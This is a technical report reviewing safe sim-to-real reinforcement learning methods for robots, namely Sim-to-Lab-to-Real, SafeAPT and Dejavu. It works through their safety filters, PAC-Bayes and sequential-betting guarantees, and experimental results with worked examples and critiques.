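*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot to cross furnished rooms using a colour camera. A performance policy learns to reach a target, and a backup policy learns to avoid obstacles. Each policy outputs a forward speed and a turning rate ten times a second.

The backup policy comes with a safety critic, which uses the same kind of reachability calculation as UNISafe. Let ℓ be the robot's clearance, its current distance to the nearest obstacle. For an observation o and an action a, the critic learns the value

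$$Q(o,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell,\;\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Big\}$$

where o′ is the next observation. (Hsu and colleagues write it with the opposite sign.) As γ approaches 1, this becomes the smallest clearance on the path ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible after action a. Training starts with γ at 0.8, so that the value depends mostly on immediate danger, and gradually raises it to 0.99 or 0.999.

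The safety filter, called the *shield*, overrides the performance policy's action if the action's value is below a threshold, such as 0.10 metres. Suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from a table, and the best value it can reach after the proposed action is 0.08 metres. With γ at 0.99, the action's value is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.08, or about 0.084 metres. This is below the threshold, so the backup policy takes over. Unlike UNISafe and SEVI, the shield doesn't check how well the data support the prediction.

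Because clearance shrinks gradually, the critic can learn from near misses. Two earlier methods, SQRL and Recovery RL, predict the risk of a collision and learn only from whether one happened. Hsu and colleagues' robot had 4% to 77% fewer safety violations than robots trained with these methods during the second stage of training, across five types of simulated room.

The two policies share one pool of experience. At first the backup policy chooses half or all of the actions, depending on the type of room, and the shield is off. As training continues, the performance policy chooses more of the actions and the shield is on more often. When the shield overrides an action, the backup policy learns from the action that the robot executed. The performance policy learns as if its own proposal had led to the result, so it learns which proposals end badly. When Hsu and colleagues left the shield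 off throughout training, violations continued at a constant rate.

### A bound for rooms the robot has never seen

The method trains a family of policies. The performance policy also receives a list of 20 or 30 random numbers, z, drawn anew for each run, and different values of z produce different routes around the furniture. The first stage, Sim, rewards this variety. Both networks' weights then stay fixed. The second stage, Lab, changes only the mean and spread of each number in z, which makes the more successful routes more common.

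This design allows Hsu and colleagues to use a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which limits how much worse a family of policies can do in new environments than in the ones that trained it. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let P₀ be the distribution of z after Sim, P the distribution after Lab, and N the number of Lab rooms. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of those rooms,

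$$R(P)\;\ge\;\hat R(P)-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

R is the average success rate over all rooms of the same kind, and R̂ is the average in the N Lab rooms. The same formula applies to the safety rate, the share of runs without a collision. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the Lab stage moved the distribution of z. The further it moved, the more the policies may have adapted to quirks of those rooms, so the formula subtracts more.

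With 1,000 rooms and δ = 0.01, the deduction is 6.6 percentage points if the distribution does not move. Shifting one component of z by a standard deviation adds 0.5 to the divergence. Shifting all 20 adds 10, which raises the deduction to 9.7 points. With 100 rooms, the two deductions are 19.5 and 29.7 points.

Hsu and colleagues calculate their results with a tighter version of the bound, which helps most when failures are rare. If a robot had no failures in 1,000 rooms and the distribution were unchanged, the tighter version would give a guarantee of about 99%, compared with 93.4% from the formula above.

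An engineer could instead test one finished policy in 1,000 fresh rooms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, would then give a deduction of only 4.8 points. But those rooms could not be used for training, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound allows the same rooms to be used for both training and evaluation.

### From Lab rooms to real ones

The bound covers real rooms only if the Lab rooms are independent random draws from the same distribution as the real ones and P₀ is fixed before the Lab stage begins. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, likewise calls how the data are generated central to any meaningful guarantee of this kind.

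Only the Lab stage has to resemble reality in this way, not the first simulator. If the first simulator is poor, the Lab stage has to move the distribution further or accept a lower success rate, which weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it.

In these experiments the Lab stage was itself a simulator. Hsu and colleagues used a data set of professionally designed room layouts and furniture, measured how the real robot moves, and matched the simulated camera to the real one. Their guarantee therefore covers only new simulated rooms, because an "environment" in the theorem includes images and physics as well as furniture. If every real room looks even slightly different from every simulated one, the two distributions don't overlap, and the theorem alone implies nothing about real rooms. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no shift between Lab and reality, and argue that the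 guarantee is still useful if the shift is slight.

The number of rooms matters only for features that vary between them, so a thousand rooms with the same simulated dry floor provide only one example of a floor.

A physical Lab would solve this problem, but it would take a lot of robot time. To compute the bound, Hsu and colleagues sampled 1,000 values of z for every room, or a million runs for 1,000 rooms. Each run lasts up to 20 seconds, so a real robot could need 231 days of continuous driving. Far fewer runs per room would still give a bound, though a looser one. Hsu and colleagues suggest that companies with large test facilities or fleets could run the Lab stage on hardware.

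### Guaranteed and observed rates

The most realistic experiment used 500 rooms for Sim and 1,000 for Lab. A four-legged Ghost Spirit robot then made 30 runs with each of three methods, three at each of ten locations in a university building. The table gives the results, with the robot's counts calculated from the reported proportions.

| | With shield | Without shield | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safety | 70.8% | 30.4% | none |
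| Safety in new simulated rooms | 79.4% | 36.7% | 71.3% |
| Safety on the robot | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Guaranteed success | 70.1% | 29.7% | none |
| Success in new simulated rooms | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Success on the robot | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

(The text of the paper describes the shield as raising the success bound from 0.366 to 0.786, but the results table lists these as the observed rates.)

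The bound is reasonably tight, since the guaranteed safety rate is less than nine percentage points below the rate in new simulated rooms. The guarantee is weak because the robot collided in about a fifth of the simulated runs, and no statistical method could give a strong guarantee for a robot that collides that often. A guaranteed safety rate of 71% is too low for a home with children, one of the applications Hsu and colleagues have in mind.

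The robot did much better in simpler rooms. With 100 Lab rooms, the guarantee was 79.3% and the observed safety rate was 95.4%. With 1,000 Lab rooms, the guarantee rose to 91.1% but the observed rate stayed the same. In rooms with densely packed furniture, going from 100 to 1,000 Lab rooms raised the guarantee from 41.2% to 63.0% and the observed rate from 58.3% to 70.9%.

The 26 safe runs out of 30 are consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it precisely. If the runs were independent, they would fit any true safety rate between about 70% and 95%, but three runs in the same room are not fully independent. Hsu and colleagues also picked locations that resembled the Lab rooms, whereas the theorem requires random ones.

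Adding the shield reduced collisions from 17 to 4 in the same ten places. Some of this reduction may be due to speed, because the backup policy drives at 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second and the performance policy at 0.5 to 1. The version without a shield was also a weak baseline. In the furnished rooms, a family of unshielded policies did worse than a single unshielded policy, possibly because frequent collisions disrupted the family's training. The shielded version had fewer collisions than SQRL, 4 against 10, but this difference could be due to chance.

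The backup policy could also be too cautious. At one of the ten locations, it kept steering the robot away from the centre of the room, and all three runs ended before the robot reached the target. The robot did reach it when the threshold was lowered from 0.10 metres to 0.05. But in the simulated Lab rooms, the same change reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 67.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.15 also reduced success slightly, to 76.2%, and in one example the backup policy steered the robot away from the target and then failed to escape a nearby wall.

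The policies controlled only speed and direction, and the simulator treated the robot as a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The hardware trials are therefore better evidence about transferring vision and navigation than about foot contact or motor limits. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that a policy can keep succeeding at its task on hardware while its safety interventions come too late. A shield that predicts clearance correctly for the simulated circle could intervene too late on hardware if the legged robot takes longer to stop.

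### Choosing the next trial on the real robot

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) learns from the real robot instead of using a realistic intermediate simulator. In the main experiment, a robot arm must hit an ice hockey puck so that it slides to a target without coming too close to the edge of a table. The friction between the puck and the table is unknown.

Before any real trial, the program builds a *repertoire* of policies in simulation. It divides the possible outcomes, here the places where the puck can stop, into cells. It then generates random policies and runs each one under many dynamics, such as different friction coefficients. Each policy gets its lowest safety score across these runs and goes into the cell for its average outcome. If the cell already has a policy, the program keeps the safer one. It then makes small random changes to stored policies and tests the new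 versions the same way, until it has a relatively safe policy for most cells.

On the real robot, two *Gaussian processes* predict the reward and safety score of every policy in the repertoire. A Gaussian process gives each input a predicted mean and a standard deviation, on the assumption that similar inputs have similar values. The initial means are the simulated scores. After a trial with outcome x₁ and measured safety score y₁, the prediction for another outcome x changes to

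$$\mu(x)\leftarrow\mu(x)+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}\,\big(y_1-\mu(x_1)\big)$$

$$\sigma^2(x)\leftarrow\sigma^2(x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma_n^2}$$

where k is the current covariance between the errors of two predictions and σₙ² is the measurement noise. A trial that turns out worse than predicted lowers the predictions for similar policies. Whatever the result, it also reduces the uncertainty about them. The standard deviation is thus a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and here it describes the outcome of a whole run rather than a single step.

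The next trial must satisfy

$$\mu_c(x)-\kappa\,\sigma_c(x)\ge\lambda$$

The subscript c marks the safety model, λ is the lowest acceptable safety score, and κ sets how cautious the test is. The left side is called a lower confidence bound. Among the policies that pass this test, the program picks the one with the highest *expected improvement*, the average amount by which its reward would exceed the best reward so far, counting any shortfall as zero. This kind of search is called safe Bayesian optimization.

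### One selection step

Suppose the safety score is the puck's smallest distance from the edge, the limit is 10 centimetres, κ is 2 and the best reward so far is 0.60. After a few trials, the program has three candidates left:

| Candidate | Predicted reward | Predicted distance | Lower bound on distance | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 16 ± 5 cm | 6 cm | 0.30 |
| B | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 20 ± 4 cm | 12 cm | 0.15 |
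| C | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 30 ± 3 cm | 24 cm | 0.05 |

A has the highest expected improvement, and its predicted distance is above the limit. But its lower bound is only 6 centimetres, so the program excludes it. B and C both pass, and B has the higher expected improvement, so the robot tries B.

The result of that trial can make A available. Suppose the errors for A and B have a covariance of 16 cm², and measurement noise is negligible. B's variance is also 16 cm², so each centimetre of difference between B's result and its prediction shifts A's prediction by a centimetre in the same direction. A's variance falls from 25 to 9 cm², so its standard deviation is now 3 cm. If B's puck stays 22 centimetres from the edge, A's prediction rises to 18 and its lower bound to 12, and the program may try A next. If the distance is only 17 centimetres, A's prediction falls to 13 and its lower bound is 7, so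 A stays excluded.

If the Gaussian process is accurate, a policy that only just passes with κ = 2 has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. Over 15 independent trials with that risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 29%. However, Kaushik and colleagues tuned the settings of their Gaussian processes by transferring policies between simulators. These settings determine how strongly a good result in one trial counts as evidence about other policies. If safety scores vary more abruptly between policies in reality than in simulation, the model will be overconfident and the true risk will be higher than calculated.

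### Hockey trials without a violation

Kaushik and colleagues ran the hardware experiment eight times, each with a new repertoire and a budget of 15 trials. They placed the target only 10 centimetres from the safety boundary. The second column gives the highest reward before any violation, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Reward | Violations per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0 |
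| Simulated safety scores only | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 4.4 ± 4.4 |
| Repertoire from one simulated friction | 0.79 ± 0.31 | 3.0 ± 1.6 |
| Constrained search without a repertoire | 0.43 ± 0.35 | 0.72 ± 0.86 |

If every experiment used its full budget, SafeAPT ran 120 trials without a violation. If those trials were independent, the violation rate would be below about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that version relied on the worst safety score from simulation and never corrected it with real data. It broke the limit in almost a third of its trials, so even a worst case over varied friction did not reliably predict safety on the real table. In 15 simulated repetitions of the hockey task, the same version averaged 15.7 violations in 20 trials, while SafeAPT averaged 0.07, or one violation across all 15 repetitions. SafeAPT was less reliable with a simulated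 arm that had to reach a goal between forbidden regions, averaging 0.33 violations in 20 trials, compared with 0.93 without the safety model.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because removing the safety model removes both the correction from real data and the margin κσ. Setting κ to zero would have kept the correction and removed only the margin. Replacing κσ with a constant margin of the same average size would have tested whether it helps to be more cautious where the model's predictions are less certain.

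### An earlier protective policy

Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, had already separated the task from self-protection. They trained a task policy for walking and a protective policy for not falling, along with a network that estimates how safe the robot would be if it took one step with the task policy and then followed the protective one. Switching depends on two thresholds, which keep the robot from alternating rapidly between the policies. With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the protective policy takes over when estimated safety falls below 0.6 and hands back control only when it rises above 0.8.

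In a new environment, the robot starts with the protective policy alone and lowers one threshold step by step until it falls over. It then lowers the other threshold until it falls over again. This limits the search to two unsafe trials, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay upright afterwards.

All the tests were simulated. On four robots, the method earned 1.7 to 4.8 times as much reward in the altered environments as domain randomization alone. A version that searched for the thresholds with Bayesian optimization earned 10% to 26% more than that, but averaged seven to ten failed trials. SafeAPT addresses this weakness by using a lower confidence bound to rule out trials before they happen.

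Yu and colleagues also provide evidence that a protective policy transfers more easily than a task policy, which is a basic assumption behind backup policies. On three of the robots, the task policy lasted 15% to 30% of the maximum run length in the new environment, while the protective policy lasted 75% to 100%. They suggest this is because the protective policy tends to bring the robot into stable poses, such as standing upright, where small changes in the physics matter less.

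### Accurate simulation or real trials

Sim-to-Lab-to-Real requires an intermediate stage that closely resembles reality and contains hundreds of independent environments. If that stage is simulated, the robot faces no danger before deployment. SafeAPT works with a rough simulator, but someone has to reset the robot after each trial, measure a safety score, and accept the risk of a violation. This is easy with a puck, and a walking robot might survive a few falls, but a spacecraft that collides with a satellite can't try again. As and colleagues present SPiDR as needing neither real data nor a highly realistic simulator, although tuning its penalty weight also took runs on the robot.

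Recent work with a small drone suggests that a better simulator can roughly predict safety on hardware. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a policy in a simple simulator, then ran it on 100 trajectories in a more detailed one with realistic flight-control software. The constraint cost rose from 0.669 to 0.863, and the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary grew from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres. The real drone flew ten of these trajectories with a constraint cost of 0.836, much closer to the detailed simulator's figure than to the simple one's. It had no intrusions, but ten flights are too few to rule out even a rate of one in four. The study suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for the difference. The worst intrusion in the detailed simulator, 97.1 millimetres, gives an idea of the margin required.

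The bound that Hsu and colleagues use requires independent rooms, but when a robot learns during one long run, each step in its data depends on the last. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that accounts for this dependence through the *mixing time*, roughly how long a system's current state takes to stop depending on where it started. They report informative guarantees on several continuous control tasks. *PAC-DP* (2026) builds a PAC-Bayes penalty into the training of diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations by turning random noise into actions step by step.

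*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) goes further than SafeAPT, which can only choose from a fixed repertoire, by improving the policy itself on the robot. Its method, SOOPER, started with a simulator-derived policy for a remote-controlled race car, using a physics-based simulator, and refined it with real driving data. The final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the initial one, and the car stayed within its safety constraint throughout learning. This result is encouraging for a fast machine that makes 60 decisions a second, but the method still depends on having an initial policy that is safe enough to run.

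Tangri and Calliess object to deciding whether to deploy a policy by running trials of "the very policy whose safety is in doubt". Their own method certifies a policy without running it on the real system. The objection applies to SafeAPT because even its most cautious first trial relies on a prediction from the simulator.

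## Dejavu: a statistical test before a policy is deployed

Tangri and Calliess propose Dejavu, a method for a machine that is already in operation. A safe policy, the *incumbent*, controls the machine, and engineers have trained a *candidate* in simulation to replace it. Dejavu uses recordings of the incumbent to calculate an upper bound on the cost the candidate would incur on the same machine. The candidate takes over only if that bound is within the cost budget. The calculation doesn't use the simulator, so a bad simulator wastes data by producing candidates that fail the test, but it doesn't make the test less reliable.

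### Judging one policy from another's runs

Suppose a walking robot chooses between a long stride, with a cost of 1, and a short stride, with a cost of 0. The incumbent takes the long stride 20% of the time and the candidate would take it 30% of the time. The recordings contain too few long strides to represent the candidate, so the engineer gives each one a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The average weighted cost is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which is the candidate's average cost.

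This technique is called importance sampling. In a longer run, early actions affect which states the robot reaches later, so the cost at step t gets the product of all the weights up to that step:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Here π is the incumbent policy and π̃ is the candidate. The formula omits the floor's response to a stride because that response doesn't depend on which policy chose the stride. Both policies act on the same real machine, so reweighting doesn't have to correct a simulator's physics, which it can't do.

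The weights average 1 at every step, but their product varies more between runs as the runs get longer. Suppose the two policies differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 at each step. After 1,000 steps, if the logarithm of the product is roughly normal, it has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Most runs then have a weight below one half, while about one in 40 has a weight above 6 and a disproportionate effect on the average.

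If two policies for a twelve-joint robot add normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation to their target angles, a divergence of 0.001 corresponds to shifting every target by only about 1.3% of that standard deviation. The candidate therefore has to be very similar to the incumbent, so large improvements have to be made through a series of small ones. Dejavu's training penalizes distance from the incumbent.

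To stop a few runs from dominating, Dejavu clips the product at a maximum, and gives each run the score

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t$$

where H is the length of the run. As long as no weight exceeds the clip, the average of X is the candidate's expected cost over H steps. The test then adds the largest possible cost after step H, which is γ^H/(1 − γ) if the highest cost per step is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.004 for runs of 1,000 steps but 36.6 for runs of 100 steps. One of the paper's benchmarks has 100-step runs and a cost limit of 1.4, so the test as printed could never pass there. Presumably those runs really end at step 100 and the experiment left the addition out.

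### A bet on the average cost

Engineers would like to check the result after every batch of runs and stop once the evidence is sufficient. An ordinary 95% confidence bound doesn't allow this, because its 5% error rate holds only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. Every further check gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds that hold at every sample size at once. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the candidate's average cost is below the budget. Let Y be a run's score divided by the highest possible score, and let m be the budget divided by the same number. After each run, the gambler's wealth changes to

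$$K_n=K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda\,(m-Y_n)\big)$$

where λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the run. (It has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier or SPiDR's penalty weight.) If the true average is exactly m, gains and losses cancel on average. If it is higher, the gambler loses money on average. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the candidate is within budget.

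*Ville's inequality* turns this into a probability. In a game that is fair or worse, a gambler who starts with one unit and can't go into debt will ever reach 1/α with probability at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 1/α. The gambler's expected wealth still can't exceed 1, so the probability of reaching 1/α can't exceed α. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) describes the inequality as the sequential counterpart of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit at a single fixed time.

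Dejavu's first test has a failure probability, or *level*, of 1.875%, so it promotes the candidate once the wealth reaches 1/0.01875, or 53.3. This is equivalent to promoting the candidate once an upper bound on its cost falls to the budget.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 10 and the budget is 2, so m is 0.2. With a bet of 0.625, the largest Dejavu allows here, a run with a score of 0 multiplies the wealth by 1.125. A score of 2 leaves the wealth unchanged, and a score of 10 halves it. The candidate would pass after 34 runs in a row with a score of 0, and one run with a score of 10 would cancel the gain from about six of them.

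*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses the same kind of bet, but unlike Dejavu, it uses real trials of the policy itself, which it combines with simulator results.

### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the *slack* s, the difference between the budget d and the average score. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, w their range, and the cost after step H is negligible, Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before promotion is at least

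$$2\ln\tfrac1\alpha\;\max\Big\{\frac1\kappa\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\;\frac{w-d}{s}\Big\},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2w-d}{2(w-d)}$$

and that a gambler who makes the right fixed bet needs at most

$$4\Big(\ln\tfrac1\alpha+\ln\kappa\Big)\max\Big\{1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2},\;\frac{w-d}{s}\Big\}$$

The numbers and arithmetic here are this report's own, because the paper gives no worked example. With a range of 10, a budget of 2, a slack of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and a level of 0.01875, ln(1/α) is 3.98, κ is 1.125 and (w − d)/s is 16, which is the larger term in both formulas. The bounds are 2 × 3.98 × 16 ≈ 127 and 4 × (3.98 + 0.12) × 16 ≈ 262 runs. The table shows what happens as the slack shrinks.

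| Slack | Lower bound (runs) | Upper bound, right fixed bet (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 127 | 262 |
| 0.25 | 255 | 524 |
| 0.125 | 509 | 1,065 |
| 0.0625 | 1,817 | 4,209 |

Halving the slack from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the number of runs. At smaller slacks, the variance term dominates and each halving roughly quadruples the number. The upper bound is also optimistic for Dejavu, because finding the right fixed bet requires knowing the slack and the standard deviation. Dejavu estimates its bets from earlier runs, and Tangri and Calliess don't analyse how many extra runs this takes.

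The paper's own settings are more demanding. In one benchmark, the clip is 2.72, the discount factor is 0.99 and the cost limit is 5, so scores can range up to 272. By the same formula, a candidate with no cost would need about 425 runs on average to pass the first test. A candidate whose cost is half the limit would need about 850. The test stops after 1,024 runs. On a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, 850 runs of 1,000 steps would take nearly five hours, which is practical if the incumbent is doing useful work anyway.

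A candidate exactly at the budget has no slack, so no amount of data can certify it. This is a problem because training tends to push a policy up to its budget. In all three of the paper's benchmarks, the simulated limit equals the real one and the simulator understates the cost, so candidates that used their whole simulated budget would have exceeded the real limit. Only candidates that stayed well below the limit in simulation could pass. Early candidates are likely to do so because training keeps them close to a cautious incumbent.

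A better simulator reduces the data needed by producing candidates with more real slack. But the paper's bound on this effect is of little use for robots. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, a total variation distance of only 0.0001 between the real and simulated next-state distributions could use up about one unit of slack.

### One failure allowance for many tests

The idea of testing a policy on another policy's data is older. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use one fifth of the recorded runs to search for a candidate policy and the rest to test it. They separate the data because a policy chosen for looking good on some runs will tend to look good when tested on the same runs. Their test covers reward rather than cost, and a candidate passes only if a lower bound on its performance exceeds a chosen minimum.

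The exact version of the test is very cautious. In a simple simulated task where a car must climb a hill, it needed 900 runs to find an improvement, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. Versions based on a t-test or on resampling needed fewer runs but can exceed the stated error rate. In this task, every version wrongly passed a policy less than 0.6% of the time, and the allowed rate was 5%. On another problem, *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that a bound of the exact type stayed close to zero, and it notes that a tight one can take ten million runs. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) accepts approximate confidence to use much less data.

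The guarantee from Thomas and colleagues applies to each test separately. They stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k tests, each with error probability δ, was at most 2δ. Thomas corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017). At 5% per test, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 tests.

Dividing a total allowance equally between the tests would solve this, but it requires a known maximum number of tests, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out. Dejavu instead follows *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) and releases the allowance in shrinking shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a total of 7.5%, the first three shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and 0.625%.

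If every test used only its own share, later tests would run at very small levels, about 0.003% for the fiftieth. But the number of runs depends on the logarithm of the level, so the fiftieth test would need only about 2.6 times as many runs as one at 1.875%.

Dejavu also carries the significance level of a successful test over to the next test. This is statistically valid. If the promoted candidate was safe, that test could not have promoted an unsafe one, so it used none of the allowed error probability. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and another mistake can't make it fail again.

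After a refusal, Dejavu tests the next candidate on the same recordings and collects more only if necessary. Because the tests share recordings, Dejavu has to set all their levels before the recording starts. The first test gets half of the 3.75% share, or 1.875%, and the following ones get 0.94%, 0.31%, 0.16% and so on. If the first candidate passes, the next incumbent starts with no recordings and a first level of 2.71%. If every candidate is promoted, the level approaches 4.8% instead of zero. Tian and Ramdas found in simulations that recycling levels helps noticeably only when the successes come early, so Dejavu probably gains little from it when refusals are common.

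Overall, the method guarantees a probability of at least 90% that no deployed policy exceeds the budget, however many are deployed. The remaining 10% consists of the 7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the possibility that the first incumbent was unsafe.

### Three benchmarks with simulated "production"

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three sim-to-sim tasks, with 20 random seeds for each. In every task, the target system, which they call the production environment, was a second simulator with different parameters.

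| Task | Cost of 1 per step for | Cost limit | Differences in "production" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running) | exceeding 3.21 m/s | 5 | stronger motors, less damping, up to 10% less mass |
| PointGoal (navigation) | entering a hazard region | 8 | stronger motors, less damping, altered mass, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake (crossing a 4 × 4 grid) | standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

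They compared Dejavu with three other methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which trains directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the limit. High-confidence policy improvement stayed safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. SPiDR also stayed safe. Dejavu stayed within its failure allowance in all three tasks and earned more reward than either of these two safe methods.

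Dejavu's advantage over high-confidence policy improvement could come from better candidates as much as from a better test. Dejavu trained each candidate for 4.1 million simulated steps, whereas the other method made a single CPO update from 64 recorded runs. Tangri and Calliess also didn't deploy Dejavu's candidates without testing them, so the results don't show how many unsafe policies the test prevented from being deployed.

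Dejavu used a lot of production data, an average of 9.6 million steps on the running task. SPiDR's reported count is zero, but that excludes the production runs Tangri and Calliess used to tune its penalty.

Because production was simulated, the true cost of each deployed policy could be measured over hundreds of extra runs. But 20 seeds are too few to check a 10% allowance precisely. Even if no seed had failed, the failure probability could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The paper also plots the share of seeds whose *current* policy is over the limit, which can be lower than the share that ever deployed such a policy.

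### When the bound is too low

The proof assumes that no weight ever exceeds the clip. When one does, the score underestimates the candidate's cost. This makes the upper bound too optimistic, and more data can't correct it.

Engineers can detect this from the average clipped weight at each step, which Tangri and Calliess call the *retained mass*. True weights average 1, so a lower average shows that the clip has removed something. They prove that the missing cost is at most

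$$c_{\max}\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\,(1-r_t)$$

where r is the retained mass at step t. The test doesn't add this amount to its upper bound.

In the experiments, the mean retained mass was 0.80 for the running task, 0.92 for navigation and 0.98 for the icy lake. Tangri and Calliess say that keeping candidates close to the incumbent makes the no-clipping assumption hold in practice, but by these figures it failed in all three tasks. The formal guarantee therefore didn't apply to their experiments, and the evidence that the deployed policies were safe comes from measuring them afterwards.

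The amount of missing cost is harder to determine. If the retained mass in the running task was 0.80 at every step, the formula allows up to 20 units of missing cost, four times the limit. The true figure is probably much lower, because the weights spread out over time and late steps count for little. If they spread steadily, as in the example with a divergence of 0.001, a mean of 0.80 corresponds to a maximum of about 2 units, which is still 40% of the limit. The error would reach this maximum only if there was a violation at every step where the clip applied, so it may have been small. However, the clipped runs are full of actions that the candidate is more likely to take than the incumbent, and a new danger would appear in such runs.

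Missing actions cause the same kind of error. Suppose that in some state the candidate takes actions 10% of the time that the incumbent never takes. The recordings contain no information about the cost of those actions, and the weights in that state average 0.9 instead of 1. Recordings from an incumbent that always takes the same action in a given state can't be used to certify any policy except a copy of it. The machine therefore has to keep some randomness in its actions while it works, although engineers often remove that randomness when they deploy a policy.

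Clipping is harmless in the test by Thomas and colleagues because they need a lower bound on reward, and leaving out some reward only makes that bound more cautious. Dejavu could get the same protection by measuring how far each step's cost falls below the maximum and calculating a lower bound on that instead. But most steps have no cost, so almost every step would contribute the maximum multiplied by a noisy weight, and the test would need far more data.

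Tangri and Calliess also considered clipping each action's weight before multiplying the weights together. They show that this is worse, because clipping each weight at 1 can hide all the cost the candidate incurs beyond the incumbent's.

### Starting safely and staying the same

Dejavu needs a safe incumbent policy to start from. In the two robot-like tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation with limits of 0.5 and 1, far below the real limits of 5 and 8. They chose the lower limits by testing policies under the most difficult production parameters, then certified each first policy on 256 of its own production runs. The first policy therefore has to run in production before it is certified, which Dejavu otherwise avoids, and its safety during those runs depends on how cautiously the training limits were chosen.

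The proof also requires that engineers not use the current incumbent's recordings, or the results of tests on them, to train or choose the next candidate. This is harder than it sounds, because even making the next candidate more cautious after a refusal means it is no longer independent of the recordings.

The test treats runs as independent draws from a fixed set of conditions, which is reasonable for a robot that someone puts back at the start after each run. A robot that walks all day is not reset this way, and its battery and joints change as it works. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many production systems operate like this and leave them to future work.

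They also assume that the real dynamics stay the same. If 1% of the incumbent's runs crossed wet tile, those runs are included in the candidate's estimated cost. If the cleaners start polishing the floor a month later, the old recordings no longer match the building, and the retained mass won't show the change because it depends only on the two policies' actions. New recordings would show the higher cost, but only after the robot had incurred it.

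Finally, the guarantee is about expected cost, so a policy that fails badly in a small share of its runs can still pass. An engineer who cares about individual runs could change the cost to 1 for any run with a violation and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and set the limit at 0.01. The expected cost is then the probability that a run has a violation, and the test certifies that this is at most 1%. With the clip used in the benchmarks, scores range up to 2.72. If the candidate's true violation rate is 0.5%, the slack is 0.005, and the first test needs at least 4,300 runs on average. At 20 seconds per run, the incumbent would have to walk for about 24 hours.

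## What evidence would show that the combination works

Dejavu's test can pass any policy whose cost is within budget, whatever made it safe. To show that an uncertainty estimate deserves some of the credit, an experiment has to support four separate claims:

1. The confidence that the estimate states matches what happens on the hardware.
2. The estimate rises before violations.
3. Acting on the estimate reduces violations.
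4. The reduction is larger than the same amount of plain caution would have achieved.

An experiment that only counts violations can't establish the fourth claim, because slowing down at random moments may also prevent some of them.

### Calibration on the real machine

To test whether the uncertainty estimate predicts safety violations, the robot should run a policy trained with safety constraints and record the estimate without acting on it. If a safety filter responded to a warning, the predicted violation might never happen, and nobody could tell whether the warning was right. Some of these test runs will end in violations, so a walking robot would need a tether or padding.

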